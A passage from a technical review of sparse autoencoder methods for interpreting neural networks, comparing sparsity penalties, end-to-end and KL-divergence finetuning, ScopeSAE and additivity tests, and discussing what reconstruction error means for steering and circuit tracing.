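All the scores are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of at most 0.003, so most of the gains are much larger than the noise. The exceptions are for SigLIP2 with the L1/L2 penalty, which barely changed the scores. On ImageNet, the score stayed at 0.586 for $k = 32$ and fell from 0.576 to 0.575 for $k = 64$.

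Some reliable gains are small. The largest gain for CLIP at $k = 32$ is 0.029, and people's judgements hardly agreed with the score when two latents' scores differed by that little. The ViT gains are several times larger.

Lowering $k$ is the usual way to raise monosemanticity. For CLIP on ImageNet, going from $k = 64$ to $k = 32$ without a penalty raised the monosemanticity score from 0.464 to 0.498 but increased reconstruction error by 28%. Adding the off-support penalty at $k = 64$ raised the score to 0.505 without increasing the error. Across all the image models and datasets, 12 SAEs with this penalty can be compared with a baseline that has half their $k$. The penalised SAE had a higher score in nine of these comparisons and a lower error in all 12. This is good evidence that the penalty does more than lowering $k$ would.

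Jacquier and colleagues checked the result with class labels instead of a judge model. For each latent, they found the ImageNet class that activated it most often and calculated its class purity, the share of its activating images that belonged to that class. At $k = 32$, average purity on the ViT rose from 24% to 38% with the off-support penalty and to 31% with the L1/L2 penalty. On CLIP, it rose from 22% to 28% with the off-support penalty and to 23% with the L1/L2 penalty. Purity improved in every setting except SigLIP2 at $k = 128$ with the L1/L2 penalty.

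The purity gains may partly reflect how often latents are active. The validation set has 50,000 images, about 50 per class. With $k = 32$, these produce at most 1.6 million activations, or an average of 195 per latent. A latent active on 195 images can't have a purity above about 26%, because only about 50 of those images can belong to the same class. An average purity of 38% is possible only if many latents are active on far fewer images.

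The penalty may therefore have made some latents active less often and others more often. Since every latent counts equally in the average, that alone could raise purity, and perhaps monosemanticity too. The paper doesn't report how often latents are active. Purity weighted by activation strength also rose on the ViT, from 42% to 55%, but the same objection applies. Another problem with purity is that a latent for stripes, say, could be perfectly coherent but score low because it responds to many classes.

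Example images suggest that the off-support penalty mainly makes weak activations more consistent with a latent's main concept. On the ViT, images that barely activated a penalised latent usually still showed its main concept, but in the baseline they often didn't. Most of the examples come from ranks fixed in advance, which guards against picking flattering ones, but all are from the top 5% of latents by monosemanticity.

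The gains also carried over to new data. When Jacquier and colleagues tested the ImageNet SAEs for the ViT on Open Images, the score at $k = 32$ was 0.360 with the off-support penalty and 0.261 without it.

Dead latents don't explain these results, though they might explain those for the L2 penalty on the weights. The off-support penalty often reduced the number of dead latents, for instance from 69 to 9 on SigLIP2 and Open Images at $k = 128$. The L1/L2 penalty tended to increase it, but never to much more than 3% of the dictionary.

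### Why the error can fall

With the L1/L2 penalty, the ratio was below 1 in all 18 combinations of image model, dataset and $k$, and as low as 0.89. With the off-support penalty, it ranged from 0.97 to 1.005. The lower errors can't come from using more latents, because the Top-k step limits every SAE to at most $k$ active latents.

The rule also didn't require errors this low. On the ViT with ImageNet at $k = 32$, the error with the L1/L2 penalty was 11% below the limit. Either monosemanticity had already peaked at that $\lambda$, or the search did not include stronger settings that would also have met the limit.

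Jacquier and colleagues explain why the penalties need not raise the error. The off-support penalty acts only on values that the decoder never receives. The L1/L2 ratio doesn't change with the overall size of the code, so penalising it doesn't push that size away from what reconstruction needs. Jacquier and colleagues don't explain why the error should fall.

The penalty may steer training towards a better SAE than plain training finds, as conjectured for the earlier ratios below 1. Ordinary SAEs do leave room for improvement. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an ordinary SAE encoder, a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, can't always find the best sparse code, a shortfall called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that insufficient training can also contribute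 to this gap. In language models, Gao and colleagues noticeably reduced a Top-k SAE's error with the same kind of refit that Bal used on toy data.

The penalised SAE and the baseline have the same kind of encoder, so the penalty can reduce only the part of the gap that comes from imperfect training. It might do this by giving rejected latents a gradient, which could stop them from narrowly displacing better ones. However, the off-support penalty also gives them a gradient, and it hardly reduced the error. The larger drop with the L1/L2 penalty more likely has to do with how it reshapes the selected values.

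Reduced overfitting, the other explanation suggested earlier, is also possible here, because training passed over the same images 50 times and the reported errors are for images outside the training set. Errors on the training images would help separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report them.

### Changing k after training

Gao and colleagues found that Top-k SAEs overfit to the $k$ used in training. Keeping many more latents than that later makes the error rise instead of fall, because the reconstruction then includes values that training never constrained. In the five-latent example, raising $k$ from 2 to 4 would add both 2s to the reconstruction, whether or not they belong in it.

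With either penalty, the error barely changed when Jacquier and colleagues kept more latents than in training, because the extra values were close to zero. When they kept fewer, only the L1/L2 penalty beat the baseline, and its advantage grew as they removed more.

Other methods achieve this robustness by training at several values of $k$ together. Gao and colleagues added a second reconstruction loss at $4k$, which slightly increased the error at $k$. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues introduced HierarchicalTopK in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability and Accuracy*. It had 15% more error than a standard Top-k SAE in the GPT-2 comparison described earlier. The L1/L2 penalty seems to add less error, but the results for these other methods come from language models, and a fair comparison would need the same activations.

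The L1/L2 penalty also helps a classifier that uses only part of the code. Jacquier and colleagues kept each image's strongest activations, varying the number from 1 to 32, and trained a linear probe to identify the image's ImageNet class from them. They summarised accuracy over this range as a normalised area, which would be 1 for a perfect probe. For CLIP, the penalty raised the area from 0.60 to about 0.7. With 32 activations, the accuracies were nearly equal, at 80.9% and 81.5%.

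Each image can use different latents in this test, unlike in the sparse probing in earlier sections, so the test doesn't show that a few fixed latents can identify a class. With the full code at $k = 64$, the baseline and both penalised SAEs reached about 82% on CLIP. The L1/L2 penalty puts the useful information into fewer activations per image, which matters only when the rest have to be discarded.

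## Objectives that preserve the model's output

Mean squared error treats an error of a given size the same in every direction. A language model doesn't, because it may depend heavily on some directions of an activation and hardly at all on others. Some researchers therefore train SAEs to keep the model's output the same, even if the reconstruction is less accurate. (The Mahalanobis loss described earlier also weights directions unequally, but by how much the activations vary along them, not by their effect on the output.)

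### Equal errors with unequal effects

Suppose a language model has only two possible next words, "yes" and "no", and its activation has two coordinates. The probability of "yes" is $1/(1+e^{-2x_1})$, where $x_1$ is the first coordinate, so the second coordinate has no effect on the output. For the activation $(1, 3)$, that probability is 0.88.

To measure how much a reconstruction changes the output, researchers usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

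$$D = \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{\hat{p}_v}$$

where $p_v$ is the original model's probability for word $v$ and $\hat{p}_v$ is the probability with the reconstruction in place. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are the same.

| Activation | Squared error | Probability of "yes" | KL divergence | Loss if the next word is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 3)$, the original | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.13 |
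| $(1, 2)$ | 1 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.13 |
| $(0, 3)$ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| $(2, 3)$ | 1 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| $(1, 0)$ | 9 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.13 |

Three of the reconstructions have a squared error of 1. One of them doesn't change the output, one makes the two outcomes equally likely, and one makes the model more confident. The reconstruction $(1, 0)$ has a squared error of 9 but doesn't change the output either.

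If an SAE has one latent per coordinate and can use only one, training on squared error favours the second latent because its value is larger. The result, $(0, 3)$, is a poor choice here. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues argue that ordinary training neglects features like the first coordinate, which have small activations but a strong influence on the output. Their gradient SAEs select the top $k$ latents based on the output's sensitivity as well as the size of the activations.

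In real models, unlike in this example, the directions that matter change from token to token. The model also uses each activation when it predicts later tokens, so a direction with no effect on the next token may still affect a later one.

### End-to-end training

A direct remedy is to put the change in output into the loss. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared three kinds of SAE. The ordinary kind, which they call local, minimises squared error plus an L1 penalty. The end-to-end kind replaces the squared error with the KL divergence:

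$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = D + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

At each training step, the language model runs once normally and once with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations. The gradient then passes back through the rest of the model into the SAE, and only the SAE's weights change.

This loss doesn't require the reconstruction to resemble the activation. In the two-word example, $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -50)$ are equally good. An end-to-end SAE could therefore reach the right output by a route that the original model doesn't use. The third kind of SAE discourages this by also comparing the activations in later layers:

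$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = D + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 + \beta\sum_{l}\lVert x^{(l)} - \hat{x}^{(l)}\rVert_2^2$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is the normal activation at a later layer $l$, $\hat{x}^{(l)}$ is the activation there when the model runs on the reconstruction, and $\beta$ weights the difference between them.

Braun and colleagues found that end-to-end SAEs needed fewer than half as many active latents per token as local SAEs for the same effect on the model's performance. End-to-end SAEs that were also trained to reconstruct later layers' activations were about as easy to interpret as local ones. End-to-end training took 2.5 times as long as local training.

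### A short finetune with an output term

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of the benefit doesn't need end-to-end training throughout. His SAEs trained on squared error as usual and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. With $E$ for the squared error at the SAE's own layer, the loss in this last stage is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E + \alpha D\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{E}{D}$$

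The two terms can differ by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model and layer, so a fixed $\alpha$ would need tuning for each combination. Karvonen instead recalculates $\alpha$ for every batch. If $E$ is 2 and $D$ is 0.01, $\alpha$ is 200 and the loss is 2, the same as the squared error alone. An L1 penalty tuned for the first stage therefore keeps roughly the same strength in the second.

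The training software has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant when it calculates gradients. Otherwise $\alpha D$ would always equal $E$, and the divergence would have no influence. With $\alpha$ held constant, the gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}E\left(\frac{\nabla E}{E} + \frac{\nabla D}{D}\right)$$

so a 1% fall in the divergence is worth as much as a 1% fall in the squared error. The SAE will accept a slightly higher MSE if the divergence falls by a larger percentage.

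The finetune closed 20% to 50% of the gap in next-token loss between the normal model and the model running on reconstructions. For example, if the reconstructions had raised the loss from 2.50 to 2.60, the finetune would lower it to between 2.55 and 2.58. For Gemma-2-2B SAEs with $k$ of 40, 80 or 160, finetuning matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same data, in about half the time. With $k = 20$, it did worse and had not finished converging.

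The saving in computation can be much larger than half. Karvonen gives the example of training six SAEs on a middle layer. Training with the divergence needs about four times the computation per token, the model must run through all its layers instead of half, and the six SAEs can't share stored activations. Together these multiply the computation needed for the activations by up to $4 \times 2 \times 6 = 48$.

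Karvonen shows the effect on MSE only in charts, so the MSE ratio isn't known. One chart compares training on the combined loss with training on the divergence alone. The language model's loss was almost identical in both cases, but the MSE was much worse without the squared-error term. The extra error brought no benefit, presumably because it lay in directions that hardly affect the output.

Several other fixes achieved much of the same gain. A small correction layer after the SAE gave about 60% of it, and a rank-2 LoRA update, which changes each of the SAE's weight matrices along only two directions, gave more than half. Adding a correction layer after the finetune brought little further improvement. Much of the harm that reconstructions do to the output therefore seems to come from a simple, shared error that an SAE can correct without new features.

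Finetuning didn't consistently make the latents themselves more useful. On *SAEBench*, finetuned ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL but did worse on SCR. Top-k SAEs changed less, improving on SCR and TPP, which are unreliable metrics, and getting worse on RAVEL. The ReLU SAEs may have had more to gain, because the L1 penalty had shrunk their values and their reconstructions disturbed the model more before finetuning.

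SAEs trained end to end from the start did notably worse than ordinary SAEs on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, even though they preserved the model's loss about as well as the finetuned SAEs did. The earlier, more favourable finding that end-to-end training doesn't harm interpretability came from a different test, in which a language model explains each latent.

Karvonen suspects the lower scores come from training on consecutive tokens instead of shuffled activations. But the ordinary SAEs in that comparison saw the same unshuffled data, so the lack of shuffling can't be the whole reason unless it harms end-to-end training more. Larger batches, which should dilute the effect of similar neighbouring tokens, also made little difference when he tried them during finetuning.

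### ScopeSAE

Reconstructions can even improve the model's predictions. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) report this in *ScopeSAE* for an SAE with a much higher reconstruction error than its baseline. They kept the ordinary squared-error loss and changed which activations the SAE learns from.

For each token, they score every layer from 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct:

$$s_l = \nabla_{x^{(l)}} \log p(\text{next token}) \cdot x^{(l)}$$

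Each layer $l$ gets a score that estimates how much the log-probability of the next token would fall if the activation at that layer were zero. The layer with the highest score supplies the activation for that token, and a single Top-k SAE with 16,384 latents is trained on the chosen activations. At test time, the reconstruction goes back into the model at the chosen layer only.

These are the results at $k = 64$. RouteSAE is an earlier method in which a small trained network chooses the layer:

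| SAE | Layers used | Normalised error | KL divergence | Change in next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | 3 to 11 | 0.24 | 495 | −0.20 |
| Top-k | 11 | 0.13 | 109 | +0.10 |
| RouteSAE | 3 for 99.4% of tokens | 0.17 | 83 | +0.11 |

Normalised error is the squared error divided by the squared length of the activation. ScopeSAE's normalised error is about 1.8 times that of the Top-k SAE. The two SAEs reconstruct different activations, so this isn't an MSE ratio in the usual sense. ScopeSAE has to cover nine layers with the same number of latents, which alone could raise its error. Zeng and colleagues also trained a separate Top-k SAE on each layer and found that all of them raised the next-token loss, but they don't list the reconstruction errors.

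The method uses the actual next token to choose the layer, which could leak the answer to the model. But when the SAE was retrained with layers chosen using the model's top guess instead, the loss still fell, by 0.21, so access to the answer isn't the cause of the drop.

Their explanation is that the SAE discards directions irrelevant to the prediction. For each token, they found the gradient of the next token's log-probability, the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise that probability most. The gradient's average absolute cosine with the reconstruction error was 0.010, compared with 0.018 for a random direction, 0.033 for the original activation and 0.042 for the reconstruction. In the median case, the reconstruction's component along the gradient was 28% longer than the original's, while its component orthogonal to the gradient was 13% shorter. On this account,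 losing the discarded part raises the squared error, but that part only interfered with the prediction.

One test split the reconstruction error into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the perpendicular part back to the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.33, and adding the part along the gradient lowered it by 0.11.

This test adds little to the finding that the original activation does worse than the reconstruction. The model's activations have 2,048 coordinates, so nearly any error has more than 99.9% of its squared length at right angles to a single given direction. Adding that part back almost restores the original activation, which is the main reason the loss rises. The rise also means that the discarded directions affect the loss. A change at right angles to the gradient has no effect only when it is very small.

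### Better prediction and faithfulness

The model's output moved much further from the original with ScopeSAE (a KL divergence of 495) than with the Top-k SAE (109). These figures are probably totals over 512-token passages, which would make them about 0.97 and 0.21 per token.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the higher divergence to better prediction, because moving probability towards the correct token also moves the output away from the original. This happens with $(2, 3)$ in the two-word example, where the loss on "yes" falls from 0.13 to 0.02 and the divergence rises to 0.13. But if the next word is "no", the same reconstruction raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02.

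ScopeSAE shows this pattern too. The loss fell by 0.44 on tokens where the model's top prediction was right and rose by 0.14 where it was wrong, so the reconstructions tend to strengthen the model's predictions, including the wrong ones. Together with the overall change in loss, these figures imply that the top prediction was right about 59% of the time.

It is surprising that this lowers the average loss. If the original probabilities matched how often each word actually followed, any change to them would raise the average loss by exactly the KL divergence. The loss can therefore fall only where those probabilities were inaccurate. Zeng and colleagues tested four models, all tuned to follow instructions, on ordinary web pages, so the models' original probabilities may have fitted this text poorly.

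The largest improvement was 1.15 per token, on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token more than tripled. The improvement was probably this large because the unmodified model performed so badly. Repeating the experiment on models without instruction tuning would be a good way to check this.

Better prediction is a different goal from faithfulness to the model. Someone investigating why a model made a mistake needs reconstructions that reproduce the mistake with about the same confidence. Another experiment by Zeng and colleagues suggests that ScopeSAE can't achieve both goals. They froze the encoder and trained the decoder for a further 20 million tokens with the KL divergence added to the loss. The divergence fell from 495 to 98, about the same as the Top-k SAE's, but the change in next-token loss went from −0.20 to +0.07.

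Because the encoder is frozen, every latent still responds to the same text, so this finetune should preserve whatever makes the latents easier to interpret. A language model scored 100 latents from each SAE on a scale of 1 to 5, and ScopeSAE's averaged 4.44, against 4.15 for the Top-k SAE. ScopeSAE also had 5,319 latents that responded strongly and often enough to count as interpretable, compared with 2,916 for the Top-k SAE, though ScopeSAE's dictionary draws on nine layers and so has more kinds of feature to find.

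### Predicting the combined effect of several latents

Researchers can also learn little from reconstruction error about whether the effects of separate latents are additive. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active latents for each prompt and removed different subsets of them from the activation. After each removal, they measured one aspect of the output, such as how strongly the model preferred the grammatical form of a verb. They then estimated each latent's effect and summed these effects to predict the results for held-out subsets.

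Suppose an output measure is 0 with neither of two latents, 1 with either one alone, and 3 with both. The separate effects add up to 2, not 3, so the latents interact. The best additive approximation still explains about 95% of the variance over the four cases. Ma and colleagues call the unexplained share, here about 5%, the additivity residual.

They compared six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, an open model from Google. Two measures describe how badly the additive predictions failed. Sign error is the share of subsets for which the prediction got the direction of the change wrong. Selection regret is how far the subset with the best predicted result fell short of the subset that was actually best. The table gives rank correlations with these two measures, over 300 prompts for each SAE:

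| Behaviour | FVU and sign error | FVU and regret | Additivity residual and sign error | Additivity residual and regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | −0.080 | 0.011 | 0.269 | 0.220 |
| Verb agreement | −0.114 | 0.005 | 0.430 | 0.235 |
| Identifying who receives something | −0.013 | 0.028 | 0.396 | 0.199 |

The correlations with reconstruction error are all close to zero, and the largest has the wrong sign, with slightly fewer mistakes where the error was higher. The additivity residual correlates more strongly, but some correlation is expected because it comes from the same additive predictions.

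The experiment couldn't have shown much harm from a high reconstruction error, because the error never reached the language model. Ma and colleagues subtracted the removed latents from the original activation:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \sum_{j\ \text{removed}} z_j d_j$$

If no latents are removed, the model runs on exactly the activation it would normally have. The experiment was designed this way so that every SAE would start from the same activation. The result is good evidence that low MSE doesn't make the effects of latents easier to combine. It isn't evidence about what happens when a reconstruction replaces the activation.

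### Uses that need faithful reconstructions

Whether an application needs a low error depends largely on whether the model ever runs on the reconstruction. Probing and reading only use the code, so the activation stays as it was. Steering can go either way. One method changes latent $j$ by $\alpha$, decodes the altered code and puts the result into the model, reconstruction error included. The other method adds the original error back:

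$$\hat{x} + \alpha d_j + (x - \hat{x}) = x + \alpha d_j$$

The reconstruction cancels out, which leaves the usual method of adding a decoder column to the activation. An SAE with a high MSE can therefore work well for steering if its decoder columns are good.

Zeng and colleagues used the first method in their steering test, which complicates the comparison. A language model judged whether steered responses were better than the unmodified model's. With the Top-k SAE, steered responses won 26% of the time when the latents associated with helpful answers were amplified and 34% when they were suppressed. If amplifying and suppressing the latents both make responses worse, the cause may be the reconstruction error rather than the latents. ScopeSAE won 62.5% of the time with amplification and 35.0% with suppression, as expected, but its advantage may also come partly from its reconstructions.

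Some applications, such as replacement models, can't avoid the error this way. In a replacement model, interpretable components replace parts of the original network. Karvonen notes that an ambitious recent attempt matched the original model's output in only about half of cases, even on fairly simple behaviours. A researcher who studies such a replacement can easily end up explaining something the original model doesn't do.

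Circuit tracing, which follows how latents in one layer influence later latents and the output, has a similar problem. A common method estimates each latent's contribution from the gradient $g$ of some output with respect to the activation. Ignoring the decoder bias, the contributions add up to

$$g \cdot x = \sum_j z_j\,(g \cdot d_j) + g \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

The last term, called the error node, is the part that no latent accounts for. Karvonen points out that it is often among the largest contributors, so it may contain something important.

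The error node's contribution depends on error in directions that affect the output, which MSE measures only roughly. In the two-word example, the gradient of the log-odds of "yes" is $(2, 0)$, and the total to explain is 2. The reconstruction $(0, 3)$ leaves all of it in the error node, while $(1, 0)$ leaves none despite having nine times the squared error. A finetune that reduces the KL divergence should therefore help circuit tracing even if it raises the MSE somewhat. Karvonen expects this too but didn't test it on circuits.

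### Lost performance as training compute

For applications that do run the model on reconstructions, it is hard to judge from the rise in next-token loss alone whether an increase of, say, 0.1 is large. In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed converting the rise into training compute. Researchers know fairly precisely how loss falls within a family of language models as training compute grows, so they can look up how much compute would give an ordinary model the same loss as the model running on reconstructions. They then divide that amount by the compute used to train the original model.

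Suppose the loss is a constant plus a part that shrinks in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the compute, and that this second part is 1.0 for the original model. If the reconstructions raise the loss by 0.1, training a model with the same loss would take $1.1^{-20}$, or about 15%, of the original compute. For a better model, whose second part is 0.5, the same rise gives $1.2^{-20}$, or under 3%. The measure is stricter for stronger models because each further reduction in their loss takes more compute.

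The earlier 10% figure for GPT-4 comes from this measure. It describes a single SAE at a single layer, and methods have improved since. If a finetune like Karvonen's halved the gap in loss, the figure would rise to roughly 30% under the same assumed curve. The loss would still match that of a model trained with less than half of GPT-4's compute, which seriously limits attempts to explain a frontier model's abilities from its reconstructions.

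The compute measure is based on next-token loss, so it does not measure how much an SAE changes the model's output. ScopeSAE lowers that loss, so it would score above 100% while changing the output far more than the Top-k SAE does. If the purpose is to explain the original model, the KL divergence from that model has to be reported with the score.
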